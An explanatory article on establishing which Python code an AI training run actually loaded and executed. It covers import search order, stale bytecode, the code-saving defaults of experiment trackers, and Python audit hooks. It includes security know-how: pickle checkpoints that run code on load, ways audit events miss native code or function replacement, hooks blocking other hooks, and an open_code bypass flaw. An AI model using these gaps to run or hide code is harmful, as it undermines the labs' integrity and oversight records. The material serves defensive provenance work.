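# Recording which code a training run actually imported and executed

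## What does it mean to know which code a run used?

Training a large AI model means running a program for days or weeks on many graphics processors (GPUs) to adjust the model's parameters to fit data. Most such programs are in Python. A run is one execution of a training job, from launch to exit. People eventually need to establish which code a particular run used, for example when an engineer is tracing a bug or a security team suspects an intruder.

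Teams usually identify the code a run used by a container image and a git commit. The container image is the packaged file system from which the job starts, and it holds the operating system's libraries, the Python interpreter and the installed packages. It is identified by a digest, a short cryptographic hash of the image's bytes that changes if any byte changes. A signature can then tie the digest to whoever holds the signing key. The commit identifies one saved state of the project's files in git, the version-control system in which most teams keep their own code. The digest and the commit are exact about what they identify, but a Python process can run code from somewhere else, and in research it often does.

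Rerunning a training job doesn't establish which code the original run used. Cesarano and Monperrus (2026) point out in *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* that someone else can check ordinary software for tampering by rebuilding it from the same source and comparing hashes, but that training doesn't allow this check. Two runs of the same training procedure on the same machines end with different weights, because GPU scheduling and floating-point rounding vary and the differences compound over millions of steps. The lab's records from the time are therefore the only account of how the model was produced, so they need to identify the code that actually ran.

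### From launch command to 1,024 Python processes

A researcher submits the job to a scheduler, a program such as Slurm or Kubernetes that assigns a cluster's machines to jobs. For a job on 1,024 GPUs with eight per machine, the scheduler picks 128 machines, starts a container from the image on each, and runs the launch command there. A launcher then starts one Python process for each GPU, and each process is called a rank. The ranks keep their copies of the model in sync by exchanging results over the network.

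Every rank is a separate interpreter that imports modules itself. If someone saves a file in a shared directory while the job is starting, rank 3 may load the old version and rank 900 the new one, in which case the run used more than one version of the code.

The container also has access to files outside its image, which the image's digest does not cover. The launch settings usually attach directories from shared storage that hold datasets, checkpoints (saved copies of the model's parameters) and very often the code itself, since rebuilding a many-gigabyte image after every changed line would be tedious.

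An image digest identifies the image's contents but doesn't list them. Cesarano and Monperrus describe images as opaque because a build recipe may stack several upstream images and install packages from several ecosystems, and no single manifest declares the result. They counted the dependencies of 48 open-source projects that together make up an AI system, from data collection to serving, which resolved to 11,508 packages. A training image needs only some of those packages, and any one run will use only part of the image.

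A git commit contains only the files that someone has added to git, as they were when committed. The files on disk, called the working tree, can differ. A job that logs its commit identifier will log the same one whether or not the researcher made an uncommitted change to the loss function ten minutes earlier.

### One import, step by step

Suppose the training script contains the line `import collate`, where `collate` is a module (a unit of Python code) that groups training examples into batches. Python looks for the name in `sys.modules`, a table of the modules that this process has already imported. If the name is there, the import ends without reading a file. *The import system* in the Python documentation explains that a program can delete an entry from the table, which forces a new search at the next import. For a dotted name such as `tools.collate`, Python first imports the parent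 package `tools` and runs its `__init__.py` file, so one import line can run several files.

If a module's name is not in `sys.modules`, Python queries a list of finders. The standard finders locate modules built into the interpreter, modules frozen into it as bytecode, and files on the search path, `sys.path`. A program can add its own finders, which may fetch modules from a web address or a database.

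Python imports the first module on its search path that matches the requested name, and gives no warning if another module of the same name exists further along. The search begins in the directory of the launched script, or the current directory if the job starts with `python -m`, according to Python documentation's *The initialization of the sys.path module search path*. It continues through the directories in the environment variable `PYTHONPATH`, then the standard library, and finally `site-packages`, which holds installed packages, including those the lab put into its signed image. Dower (2018), in *PEP 578*, the proposal that gave Python its audit hooks (functions the interpreter calls when it does something notable), mentions the common accident of naming a script `random.py`, which displaces the standard library's `random`.

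The import finder also follows an order within a single directory. In the Chromium project's copy of the source for CPython, the standard Python interpreter, it tries a package directory, then a compiled extension, then a `.py` source file, then bytecode without source. If a forgotten `collate.so` sits beside a newly edited `collate.py`, Python therefore imports the `.so` file.

Even if the finder selects `collate.py`, Python may not read it. The interpreter executes bytecode, a compact translation of the source, and caches it in a `.pyc` file to save time at the next import. By default, the `.pyc` file's header holds the source file's size and its last-modified time in whole seconds. If both match the source file on disk, Python runs the cached bytecode without opening the source. It also writes the source file's path into the loaded code, so an error message will point to a line in a file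 that Python did not read during the import.

Comparing a source file's modification time and size is a weak test of whether its cached bytecode is current. Bayer (2017) reported in *SourceLoader uses stale bytecode in case of equal mtime seconds* that if you import a module containing `x=1` and overwrite it with `x=2` within the same second, Python can go on using 1. Nick Coghlan, a Python core developer, replied that the odds were very low, which is surely right for people typing by hand. Bayer answered that programs generate modules too, and that stale bytecode, once cached, stays in use at later imports. A training job that writes code at start-up is one such program. Python can instead store a hash of the source in the `.pyc` file, though it doesn't do so by default. The "checked" variant compares the hash at import, while the "unchecked" variant uses the cache whenever it exists.

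The launch script itself does not have this problem because Python writes no bytecode for a script that it runs directly, as users worked out in the discussion thread *Rules on bytecode generation*. Python does write bytecode for an imported module if the user has write permission for the directory, so in a shared directory the first rank to import a module can write the bytecode that the other ranks load.

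Once it has the code, Python creates an empty module object, adds it to `sys.modules` and runs the file's top-level code. pythondev's *Python Import*, a set of notes on the interpreter's internals, gives the same order. Python adds the entry before running the code so that two modules that import each other do not loop forever.

A compiled extension is a shared library of machine code, usually built from C, C++ or GPU code, that the operating system maps into the process before Python calls its initialisation routine. Python has no source or bytecode for it, so CPython's loader methods for retrieving them return `None`. The library can also load other libraries, which don't go through Python's import system.

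### Present, loaded, executed

People say "the run used this file" and mean any of three things.

The weakest claim about a file is that it was *present*, meaning that a process could have read it because it was in the image or in an attached directory. For nearly every file in an image, no stronger claim is true.

A stronger claim is that some process *loaded* the code, meaning that Python found the file, created a module from it and ran its top-level code. In most modules, that top-level code is largely `def` statements, which create functions without running their bodies. A run may therefore import a file that defines forty functions and call only three of them in its training loop.

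The strongest claim is that the process *executed* a particular function, meaning that its body ran. Investigators usually want to know this, because a loss function that the run never called did not affect the model, even if its code looks worrying.

Over a whole run, each of these nearly guarantees the weaker ones, but a record made at one moment may not reflect that. If a module's top-level code raises an error halfway, Python removes the module from `sys.modules`, although half of its code has run and the modules it imported remain. Programs routinely catch such errors when an import is optional, and a list of `sys.modules` made at the end of the run will omit the failed module. A process also keeps the code it loaded, so if a researcher changes `loss.py` on the third day, the running ranks continue with the old version while the disk holds the new one.

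Python runs the launch script as a module named `__main__`. If another module then imports the same file by its ordinary name, Python loads it again as a separate module, and the two copies may differ if someone edited the file between loads.

### Stopping code and finding out afterwards

A *preventive control* is a check that can stop code before it runs, such as a rule that a second engineer must approve a change, or a cluster that rejects unsigned images. A *detective control* is a record or check that shows afterwards what ran. Preventive controls take time on every run, including the great majority in which nothing is wrong. Detective controls let the researcher go ahead, but someone has to read the records later, and by then any harm has already happened.

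Operating systems have long had preventive controls for programs, such as permission bits, verified hashes, and rules about which directories may hold executable files. Dower observes that these controls miss Python code because the kernel treats a Python file as ordinary data. He also argues that detecting intruders matters significantly more than stopping them early, because a blocked attacker tends to switch to a method that is harder to see. That is a good argument for keeping records but a much weaker one for dropping checks, because reviewing logs later can't undo the theft of a model's weights.

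Whether a check prevents unapproved code from running or only detects it depends on when the check happens as much as on the tool. Suppose every rank lists the modules it has loaded, and the job compares the lists with an approved set before the first training step. That check can prevent the training, but the modules' top-level code has already run at import.

### One run, five pieces of code

An invented run illustrates the differences. It has 1,024 ranks and a signed image. The launch command is `python train.py`, run in a git checkout on shared storage with `PYTHONPATH` set to `/shared/tools`. Five pieces of code matter, but a reviewer has only the image digest and the commit.

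| | Code | From the image digest | From the commit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | `fastopt`, an optimiser package installed in the signed image | The exact files, but not whether any rank loaded them | At most a version number in a requirements file |
| B | `loss.py`, a tracked file with one uncommitted edit | Nothing | The text before the edit, which no rank ran |
| C | `collate.py`, an untracked file in `/shared/tools` | A different `collate`, installed in the image, which no rank ran | Nothing |
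| D | `kernels.so`, an extension that the job compiles at start-up | The compiler, if the image contains it | The C++ source, if git tracks it and nobody edited it |
| E | A function that Python calls while loading a checkpoint | Perhaps the function's code, but not the call | Nothing about the checkpoint |

Digests are meant for the case where the package comes from the image (A), but even here the reviewer learns only that the files were present. If someone had left a `fastopt.py` in `/shared/tools`, Python would have imported that file instead, and the digest would have been the same.

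With the edited loss function (B) and the stray `collate.py` (C), the reviewer is worse off than if she had nothing, because she has a plausible wrong answer. She can check out the commit, read a correct `loss.py` and conclude that the loss was fine. She can also find the official `collate` package in the image and conclude that the batches were fine. Neither identifier records the edit or the search path that put `/shared/tools` ahead of `site-packages`.

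The compiled extension (D) did not exist when the lab built the image or when the researcher made the commit. Its bytes depend on the source, the compiler, the compiler's options and sometimes the build machine's processor. If each of the 128 machines builds its own copy, there may be 128 slightly different files. If the job reuses a copy from last week, that copy may not match the current source at all. A reviewer with the source and the compiler could rebuild the extension, but would have to guess the options.

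Loading a checkpoint (E) can run code if the file uses Python's pickle format, long a common way to save model parameters. Pickle stores objects as a series of instructions for rebuilding them, which can include looking up a named function in a module and calling it with given arguments. Loading the file carries out these instructions. The function may be harmless in itself and covered by the image digest, such as the standard library function that runs a shell command, but the checkpoint determines which function is called and with what arguments. Cesarano and Monperrus recall that in February 2024 researchers disclosed roughly a hundred models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, that ran malicious code on any machine that loaded them. A digest of the checkpoint would fix which instructions the ranks followed. However, Cesarano and Monperrus note that checkpoint hashes in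 general reveal nothing about the process that produced the file, so the digest would not show who put the instructions there.

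## What do experiment trackers save of the code?

Most teams that train models already use an experiment tracker, software that stores each run's settings and metrics so people can compare runs. The training script imports the tracker's library and calls it near the start of the run. Because the library runs inside the job and can read the job's files, it can conveniently record code, and all the main trackers record some.

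A tracker may save the git commit hash, a patch, copies of source files or a list of packages. A patch is a text file that lists the lines added and removed since a given commit. In the invented run, the reviewer can check out the commit and apply the patch to get the edited `loss.py` as it was on disk when the tracker made the patch. Git leaves untracked files out of an ordinary patch, so the stray `collate.py` would be missing even if it were inside the checkout.

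### Weights & Biases

Weights & Biases, one of the most widely used trackers, saves little code by default. It records only the hash of the latest commit, according to an earlier version of its documentation, *Save and diff code*. Saving source files is a separate feature that stays off for every team until a team administrator turns it on. An organisation's administrator can also lock it off so that team administrators can't change it. In Weights & Biases' published list of library settings, `save_code` defaults to `None`, neither on nor off, so the administrator's choice presumably decides whether source files are saved.

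The amount of code saved depends on what the user asks for. According to Weights & Biases' *How do I save code?*, passing `save_code=True` to `wandb.init()`, the call that starts a recorded run, saves only the script or notebook that launches the run. In the invented run, that file is `train.py`, so even with code saving on, the researcher would have no copy of the loss function she edited.

The wider options copy files from a directory. A call to `log_code()` walks through the current directory and stores every `.py` file in an artifact, the company's term for a versioned bundle of files. The `code_dir` setting does this automatically and also saves `requirements.txt` and `Dockerfile`. According to a copy of the changelog hosted by Safety CLI, `log_code()` has also collected `requirements.txt` since the release after 0.18.0. By default, neither option saves C++ sources, compiled extensions,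 shell scripts or YAML configuration files. `log_code()` accepts functions that choose which files to include, so a team can add those types, but someone has to think of it beforehand.

In a sweep, the tracker launches many runs with different settings to look for a good combination. Weights & Biases tells users to call `log_code()` in the sweep's script even if they have enabled code logging in their profile. Forgetting this call can leave hundreds of runs without saved code.

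It is unclear from Weights & Biases' own pages whether a run also gets a patch of its uncommitted changes. An old company post, *Compare Code Across Runs*, claims that the tracker had always captured the latest commit and a patch. A current support answer suggests the same, telling users that Weights & Biases logs code by default and that setting the variable `WANDB_DISABLE_CODE` stops the library from retrieving the commit hash and the patch. But the company's current page about saving code ties the patch to code logging, saying that the library generates diff files "when you log code with staged or unstaged changes".

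The last of these statements is the best to plan on, because it is the most specific and fits a default of saving only the hash. A team with code saving off should expect a commit hash and no patch. It can test this in a few minutes by starting a run with an uncommitted edit and checking whether `diff.patch` is among the run's files.

Kempner Institute's *Reproducing W&B Runs*, a handbook page from an AI research centre at Harvard, explains how to reproduce a finished run by looking up its recorded commit, checking that commit out, rebuilding the environment and launching again. Without the saved patch, anyone who did this for the invented run would train with the old loss function and have no sign that anything was wrong. The handbook does tell researchers to commit their changes before launching, but people in a hurry often skip this step.

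### When the hash leads nowhere

Suppose the researcher had committed her edit but never pushed it to the team's git server. The tracker would log the correct hash, but the commit would exist only in her checkout. A patch of uncommitted changes would be empty. If she later deleted the branch and git deleted the orphaned commit, nobody could recover the code.

Weights & Biases can make a second patch for this situation, relative to the most recent commit that the server also has. An older copy of the library's *git.py* shows how it chose that commit. It first checked the branch's upstream, the server-side branch that the local one tracks. If there was none, it searched the other branches for the nearest shared ancestor. It chose no commit in a "detached HEAD", the state git enters when a user or tool checks out a bare commit instead of a branch. Automated launch tools often do this.

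Later versions stopped searching other branches. Weights & Biases' *W&B SDK releases* lists a fix in version 0.26.0, from April 2026, for a bug that left runs without this second patch if the branch had no upstream. The fix applies only if the user sets `disable_git_fork_point=False`. Researchers often create a local branch for a quick experiment and never push it, and they still get no second patch unless they change this setting. Weights & Biases' *Class wandb.Settings* warns that the search may be slow in repositories with many upstream branches.

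The older `git.py` also searched for a repository upwards from the directory where the job started. If a job started in one checkout and imported its modules from another through `PYTHONPATH`, `git.py` logged the commit of the first checkout, even though the job might use little of its code. If it found no repository, as happens when an image build copies source files without the `.git` directory, it wrote a line to a debug log and recorded no commit. Users can supply the hash as a setting instead, but the recorded commit is then correct only if their script supplies the right hash.

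### Notebooks and ranks

Notebooks are the only place where Weights & Biases records the code that ran, rather than saving files whether or not they ran. When a user calls `wandb.init()` in a Jupyter notebook, the library adds a hook that saves the cells the session executed and the outputs they displayed. A saved notebook file can't supply this history, because people run cells out of order, edit them and run them again. The history contains only the cells, so if a cell runs `import loss`, it includes that line but not the imported file.

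Automatic saving also failed in some common notebook set-ups until late 2025. The release notes list a fix in October for notebooks in subdirectories and another in November for notebooks run in VS Code's Jupyter extension. If an older notebook run has no saved code, that doesn't necessarily mean someone switched saving off.

The notebook feature hardly matters for a job on 1,024 GPUs, but the number of processes that record their code does. Teams commonly let only one rank log to the tracker. The library has a setting that stops secondary processes from saving metadata files, so that they don't overwrite those of the primary process. If only rank 0 takes a snapshot, there is no record of what code the other 1,023 ranks loaded, and a reviewer has to assume that they loaded the same files.

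### MLflow

MLflow, an open-source tracker, tags a run with the commit hash if the launch script is in a git repository. It does the rest of its code capture when the job saves a model, so that somebody can serve that model later.

When a script logs a model, MLflow writes a `requirements.txt` file that lists the packages needed to serve the model for prediction, with version numbers. It infers these packages from what Python imports, which it observes by wrapping Python's import function. If the script provides an example input, MLflow also makes a prediction and adds any packages that the prediction needs. `fastopt`, the optimiser in the signed image, changes the model's parameters during training but is not used for prediction, so an accurate list of these packages could omit it.

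By default the list contains only the packages that MLflow identifies directly. A user can set `MLFLOW_LOCK_MODEL_DEPENDENCIES` to add their dependencies, but MLflow then works out the versions afresh with the package manager uv, and these may differ from the installed ones. If a new version of numpy came out yesterday, today's record could list a version that no rank loaded.

If MLflow finds `uv.lock` and `pyproject.toml` in the working directory, and the installed version of uv is recent enough, it exports the package list from the lock file instead of inferring it from imports. MLflow's maintainers label this feature experimental, but it is on by default. The lock file lists what the team meant to install, so it is better for rebuilding the environment but may be worse for investigating what a run used. If the team updated `uv.lock` last week but the job still runs in an image from last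 month, the exported list describes the new packages, while the job ran the old ones.

MLflow has two ways to save the team's own source files with a model. With `code_paths`, the user names the files or directories. With `infer_code_paths`, which is off by default, MLflow follows the imports from the model's definition and copies the modules it finds. Inference works only for models the user defined as Python functions, and only for modules inside the current working directory. It also misses anything defined in the launch script, because it can't capture code in the `__main__` module. Researchers often put their newest ideas in that script because it is the quickest place to try them. MLflow's maintainers advise moving important functions out of it.

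MLflow doesn't support loading two models in one Python process if their code includes modules with the same name but different contents. The first model's `my_model` stays in `sys.modules`, so when the second model's code imports `my_model`, it can get the first model's code. An investigator comparing last week's model with this week's should load each in a separate process.

### Comet, Neptune, ClearML and Sacred

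Other trackers save uncommitted edits by default. Comet, a commercial tracker, logs the file in which the script created the experiment, the git commit and "uncommitted files", according to Comet's *Log code* (2025). Neptune, also commercial, records the commit, its author and message, the branch, and a `diff.patch` file, according to Neptune's *Enable or disable Git tracking*. With either tracker, the reviewer of the invented run could recover the loss function that the ranks used.

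Neptune also stores a yes-or-no field for whether the working tree had uncommitted changes. Even without a patch, that field would have been enough to stop the reviewer from trusting the clean `loss.py`.

Comet's and Neptune's records may not match the code that ran. If a team creates its Comet experiments inside a shared helper module, Comet's rule selects the helper, and the training script is saved only if it is in git or someone logs it. Comet's `log_code()` also accepts a string of text and a name for it, and can overwrite an earlier entry with the same name, so an entry on a run's code tab is whatever the script passed in. Neptune overwrites the patch when someone resumes a run. If a long training job crashes and resumes repeatedly, the surviving patch may describe only the code since the last restart, while most of the training used earlier code.

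ClearML, an open-source tracker, stores the commit, a patch of uncommitted changes and a list of packages. If it finds no git repository, it stores the launch script itself. Sacred, an older tool from academic research, selects source files based on imports. When the script creates its experiment object, Sacred looks through the names the script has defined so far, finds the modules they refer to or come from, and saves those modules' source files in the experiment's directory, each with a hash. It can thus save an untracked file that a git patch would omit, but with default settings it can miss a module that only another module imports. Sacred's `--enforce_clean` option makes a run fail if the repository has uncommitted changes.

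### Provenance loggers

Some academic groups build tools that record provenance, meaning where data, models and results came from, in a standard format that other programs can read. One such tool, yProv4ML, comes from the University of Trento and Oak Ridge National Laboratory and has functions that resemble MLflow's. It automatically saves environment variables and required libraries, among other things (Padovani, Anantharaj and Fiore, 2025, *yProv4ML*). It stores source code if the user logs it as an artifact.

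Saving the environment variables helps more with the stray `collate.py` than anything the commercial trackers do by default. The record would include `PYTHONPATH=/shared/tools`. From that, a reviewer could work out that Python searched that directory before the image's installed packages, and she could look for the file there, though it may have changed since. yProv4ML can also write a provenance file for each process and link the files together, so one rank's record doesn't have to represent the others. Padovani and colleagues report using the library on more than 500 GPUs in parallel.

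*Provenance Tracking in Large-Scale Machine Learning Systems* (Padovani, Anantharaj and Fiore, 2025) describes a plan to log every console command and its output, so that a team can trace manual changes to an environment. It also describes git difference tracking as an option that users could enable. The command log would capture changes that the commit and image digest don't record, such as a researcher running `pip install` inside a running container.

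Padovani and colleagues say provenance is underused in machine learning because of the volume of data, the work of integrating the tools, and benefits that developers don't see immediately. They don't count how many recorded runs have usable code. The trackers' defaults suggest that the share is low, but a lab could easily measure its own by picking fifty old runs at random and trying to rebuild the code of each from the tracker alone.

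### A copy made at one moment

Even a full copy of the source directory captures the files at one time, while the job loads its modules at other times. Suppose rank 0 of the invented run imports `loss.py` at 09:01, and the researcher saves a new edit to the file at 09:02. At 09:03 rank 0 finishes its imports, calls the tracker and takes the snapshot. The snapshot contains the 09:02 version, which rank 0 never ran. If rank 900 was on a slow machine and imported the file at 09:04, the snapshot matches the version that rank 900 ran, even though rank 0 took it.

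Modules that load late cause the opposite error. Many scripts import their evaluation code only when the first evaluation begins, perhaps hours into the run, and by then the file may differ from the snapshot's copy. MLflow's `infer_code_paths` copies files when the job logs the model, often at the end, so it picks up any edits people made after the ranks loaded the module.

Queues cause the same kind of confusion over a longer period. A job may wait overnight for free machines while its author keeps working in the same checkout, and the job imports the files as they are when it starts. A snapshot taken from inside the job records that code correctly. A commit hash recorded by the submission script can be wrong, and so can the researcher's memory of what she launched.

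A team can prevent most of these errors by copying the code to a new directory for each run, launching from the copy and forbidding changes to it. The snapshot and the imports then come from the same files. This doesn't help with code imported from directories outside the copy, such as `/shared/tools`.

A snapshot also doesn't show which files the run loaded. Calling `log_code()` on a research checkout might save 900 Python files when the run imported only 60, and the snapshot doesn't mark those 60. It omits files that the job generates afterwards or that lie outside the directory.

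### The five pieces of code again

For the invented run, each tracker would hold the following. The rows assume the default settings unless they mention another.

| | A: `fastopt`, in the image | B: edited `loss.py` | C: stray `collate.py` | D: `kernels.so` | E: call during checkpoint loading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights & Biases | A version number at most | Text before the edit | Nothing | C++ source, if tracked and unedited | Nothing |
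| Weights & Biases with `code_dir="."` | A version number at most | Edited file in full | Nothing | C++ source, with any edits in a patch, if tracked | Nothing |
| MLflow | A version number, if prediction uses it or `uv.lock` lists it | Text before the edit | Nothing | C++ source, if tracked and unedited | Nothing |
| Comet, Neptune, ClearML | A version number at most | The edit, with the commit | Nothing | C++ source, with any edits, if tracked | Nothing |
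| Sacred | A version number, if `train.py` imports it | Edited file, if `train.py` imports it | At most its name | C++ source, if tracked and unedited | Nothing |
| yProv4ML | An entry in a list of libraries | Nothing | The search path, without the file | Compiler options, if the job sets them in environment variables | Nothing |

A version number for `fastopt` identifies the package less precisely than the image digest, which fixes its exact bytes. The version number adds information only if the tracker got it from the running process, because then it is at least evidence of what Python found there.

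The trackers could save the stray `collate.py` if someone pointed them at `/shared/tools`, but anyone who knew that the directory mattered would probably have moved the file. None of the trackers saves the compiled `kernels.so` by default. A custom file filter could include it, but this would mean storing a large binary for every run.

For the checkpoint, the Kempner Institute's handbook describes using a Weights & Biases reference artifact, which records a file's path and checksum without uploading the file. If the job logs its starting checkpoint this way, a reviewer can later confirm that she has the same file and inspect the instructions in it. The job should take the checksum before it loads the file, so that the checksum matches the instructions as they were before they ran.

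### Secrets, and why administrators turn code saving off

Researchers put passwords and access tokens in source files, and a snapshot copies them into the tracker's storage. MLflow's maintainers warn users to check for hard-coded secrets before turning on `infer_code_paths`, because it saves modules regardless of their contents.

Patches probably expose keys more often than copies of committed files do. Someone who pastes a key into a script for a quick test leaves the change uncommitted to keep the key out of git, but the tracker then uploads it in the patch. Scanners that look for keys in commits won't catch it.

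yProv4ML automatically saves environment variables, where people usually put keys to keep them out of source code. A notebook history includes displayed outputs, which may show rows of private training data. A git server's address can contain a password. The older `git.py` blanked the password before recording the address but kept the user name, where some people put an access token.

Training code is itself valuable to the company that wrote it, and a hosted tracker saves it on another company's servers, so an administrator has good reason to object. Weights & Biases's advice on turning off code logging is for users who must keep proprietary source code out of the service for privacy or compliance reasons. Labs can instead run Weights & Biases on their own servers, and its documentation describes the same organisation-wide switch for those installations. Self-hosting avoids sending the code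 to another company, but every colleague who can open the run can still see a key pasted into the code.

Administrators who want less exposure can leave code saving off. The run still records a commit hash, which reveals almost nothing to an outsider and is very useful to a reviewer. Setting `WANDB_DISABLE_CODE` removes more than necessary, because it drops the hash too. Environment variables set on the cluster are not a firm control either, because settings that a script passes to `wandb.init()` take priority.

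Another setting keeps the patch on the machine's local disk and doesn't upload it. That is a reasonable compromise on a workstation, but many clusters wipe a machine's local disk when a job ends, so the patch is lost before anyone has a reason to look for it.

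## What do Python's audit hooks report?

An experiment tracker copies files, so a reviewer still has to work out which ones the run loaded. The Python interpreter finds, reads and runs each module, and since version 3.8 it can report its actions to an audit hook, a function that someone supplies. Each report, called an audit event, has a name, such as `import`, and a tuple of arguments. If nobody has added a hook, the interpreter discards the events.

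### Adding and calling hooks

Dower's PEP 578 gave Python and C one function each for adding a hook. Python code calls `sys.addaudithook(hook)`, and the hook receives the events of the current interpreter. C code calls `PySys_AddAuditHook(hook, userData)`, where `userData` is a pointer that Python passes to the hook on each call. A C hook receives the events of every interpreter in the process and can be added before Python starts.

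Code raises an event by calling `sys.audit(name, *args)` or its C counterpart, `PySys_Audit`. Python's *Audit events table* lists well over a hundred events that the interpreter and its standard library raise. Other programs can raise their own. For example, a lab's checkpoint loader could call `sys.audit("trainer.load_checkpoint", path, digest)`, and the event would appear in the same log as the imports around it.

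For each event, Python calls the C hooks and then the Python hooks, in the order the program added them. If a hook raises an exception, Python skips the remaining hooks and abandons the operation, so a hook can stop an import. In their conference talk *Auditing hooks and security transparency for CPython*, Dower and Heimes (2019), the proposal's author and the developer who approved it, advise against stopping operations this way in most cases. They list possible responses ranging from doing nothing to killing the process, and recommend logging the event.

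Neither language has a function for removing or replacing a hook, so a module that loads later cannot switch off the logging through the public interface, though it can in other ways. CPython's own tests need temporary hooks, so they use a flag that makes the hook ignore events after the test ends. The hook stays attached until the process exits.

Adding a hook also raises an event, `sys.addaudithook`. If an existing hook raises an exception in response, Python does not add the new one. CPython's *audit tests* cover this case. If the exception is a `RuntimeError`, Python suppresses it, so the program that tried to add the hook gets no error. One tool's hook can therefore block another's in the same job. The easiest way to check that a hook was added is to raise a test event and see whether it reaches the log.

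Dower put the functions in `sys` for security, because `sys` is much harder to replace without breaking the program than the separate `audit` module he had considered. A single line in a `.pth` file, a small configuration file that Python reads at start-up, could have replaced that module with one whose functions do nothing.

### The events that concern code

The `import` event has five arguments: the module's name, a file name, and the lists in `sys.path`, `sys.meta_path` and `sys.path_hooks`. Python raises the event before looking for the module, so the file name is `None` for an ordinary module. In the invented run, the event for `collate` would contain a search path with `/shared/tools` ahead of `site-packages`, but not the path of the file Python then chose. A failed import of an optional package produces the same event as a successful one.

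A hook needs the following events to get from a module's name to its file. The `open` event includes the path and mode of a file Python is about to open. `compile` includes source text and a file name. `marshal.loads` includes the bytes of stored bytecode that Python is about to turn back into a code object. `exec` includes the code object that is about to run, with the name of the file it came from. The order of these events depends on how Python loads the module.

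| | From source | From cached bytecode | Native extension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python receives the name | `import`, no path | `import`, no path | `import`, no path |
| Python has found the file | `open` for the `.pyc`, then for the `.py` | `open` for the `.pyc` | A second `import`, with the library's path |
| Python obtains the code | `compile`, with the source text | `marshal.loads`, with the bytecode | No event |
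| Top-level code runs | `exec` | `exec` | No event |

When Python loads a module from source, the log normally also contains an `open` event for a `.pyc` file, because Python looks for cached bytecode first. Python raises this event before it tries to open the file, so the event appears even if the file doesn't exist. Only a `compile` event shows that Python used the source. After compiling, Python tries to save the bytecode, which adds an `open` event in write mode. According to gopy's *importlib bootstrap external*, a set of notes on the 3.14 loader, Python silently ignores a failed write, such as on a read-only disk.

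When Python loads a module from cached bytecode, it raises no `compile` event and no `open` event for the `.py` file. The `marshal.loads` event contains the bytes of the `.pyc` file after its header. The `exec` event that follows still has the path of the `.py` file, so a log of only `exec` events would make it look as if the source file had run.

Importing a native extension raises the `import` event twice. CPython's function for creating extension modules raises the second event, with the library's path and `None` for the three search lists. This happens just before the operating system maps the library, so a hook can still block the load. No `exec` event follows, because an extension has no Python code object. Some older-style extensions stay in a cache for the life of the process, so if a program deletes one from `sys.modules` and imports it again, Python takes it from the cache and skips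 the second event.

### Repeated and unusual imports

A repeated import raises no event, because Python finds the module in `sys.modules` and never reaches the code that raises one. The tests in CPython's *gh-138310*, a September 2025 change to the interpreter, confirm this by importing a module that is already loaded and checking that nothing is logged. If forty files import `loss`, the log contains one `import` event for it, and an investigator can't tell from that event which other files import it.

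The same change made `importlib.import_module`, a function that imports a module by name, raise `import` events. Older versions raised them only from the C code behind the `import` statement, which this function bypasses. Research frameworks often use the function to load whichever model or loss a configuration file names, so on older versions the experimental code is quite likely to be missing from the `import` events, though its `open` and `exec` events would still be there. Those two events are also the only trace when a program loads a file directly by its path, which skips the normal module search.

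For dotted names, the order of `import` events can differ from the order in which the modules run. The tests show that `import_module("test.audit_test_data.submodule")` raises the event for the submodule before the event for its parent package, although Python runs the parent's code first. The order of `exec` events is a better guide to execution order.

Python raises no audit event when an import finishes. *New GitHub issue #119402 from zooba* (zooba, 2024; zooba is Dower's GitHub account) proposed an `import/module` event that would include the result. The matching code change, CPython's *gh-119402*, names it `import.complete`. A copy of CPython's main-branch import code recent enough to include lazy imports still raises nothing at that point. For now, a hook has to check `sys.modules` afterwards to determine whether an import succeeded.

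### Code that arrives by other routes

The `compile` and `exec` events also cover code that was never a module. If a job builds a function as a string and runs it, the hook receives the string. Normal programs do this often. For example, Python's `dataclasses` module writes small functions as text and executes them, so a log will have many `compile` events with the file name `<string>`. The file name in a `compile` event is whatever the caller passed, so a program can compile any text under the name `loss.py`.

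Python raises the `code.__new__` event when a program creates a code object directly from raw bytecode, without source text. Normal training runs can trigger it, because PyTorch's `torch.compile` speeds up models by rewriting their bytecode as they run, which creates code objects directly. A reviewer needs to know which of these events a normal run of the same job produces before treating one as a possible sign of an intruder.

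Python raises the `ctypes.dlopen` event when a program loads a shared library through `ctypes`, Python's tool for calling C functions. The event includes the library's name, which may be a bare name that the operating system then looks up. If an extension loads further libraries by itself, Python raises no event. tamnd's *Audit Hooks*, a set of notes on the interpreter, explains more generally that native code can call the operating system without going through anything that raises events.

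CPython raises the `object.__setattr__` event when a program changes certain sensitive attributes of code that Python has already loaded, such as a function's `__code__` or a class's `__bases__`. Dower's proposal describes the event more broadly, as covering an object's `__class__` and any attribute of a class. An assignment like `loss.cross_entropy = my_version`, which replaces a function in a module, raises no event. The log will include the file that contains the assignment, so the reviewer can find the replacement if she thinks to read that file.

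The `pickle.find_class` event gives the module and name of each function or class that a pickle file looks up while Python loads it, but not the arguments that the file then passes. The standard `find_class` method raises the event, so if a program uses an unpickler that overrides this method, the event appears only if the new method calls the original.

### The open-code hook

PEP 578 also added a separate hook for files that Python opens in order to run them. Python does this with `io.open_code(path)`, which by default opens the file for reading in binary mode. C code can call `PyFile_SetOpenCodeHook` to install a handler, and Python then uses whatever file-like object the handler returns. Python code can't install a handler, and once one is installed, any attempt to install another fails.

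The handler can read the whole file into memory, hash it, and return an in-memory copy of the same bytes, which Dower explicitly allows. The digest then describes exactly what Python received, even if someone saves a new version right after the read. A hook that took the path from an `open` event and read the file separately could hash a different version. The `compile` and `marshal.loads` events also avoid this problem because they include the text or bytecode itself.

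The open-code handler doesn't receive strings passed to `compile` or `exec`. It doesn't receive pickle files either, because Dower treated code execution from a data file as an attack that other events should cover. Native extensions also bypass the handler because the operating system opens them itself. Dower's proposal requires Python to use `open_code` for all code that it imports or executes from a file, but Python reads the launch script by a different route from its imports, so a lab should check that `train.py` reaches its handler.

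Until this year, the handler also missed modules that exist only as bytecode. Larson (2026), in *[CVE-2026-2297] SourcelessFileLoader does not use io.open_code()*, announced the flaw in March. Dower, in *Fixes CVE-2026-2297 by ensuring SourcelessFileLoader uses io.open_code*, fixed it by adding one class name to a condition in the loader. CIRCL's *CVE-2026-2297* (2026) lists all versions before 3.10.21, and 3.11 versions before 3.11.16, among the affected releases. Training images often stay on one Python version for a long time, so a lab that relies on the handler should check whether its image has the fix.

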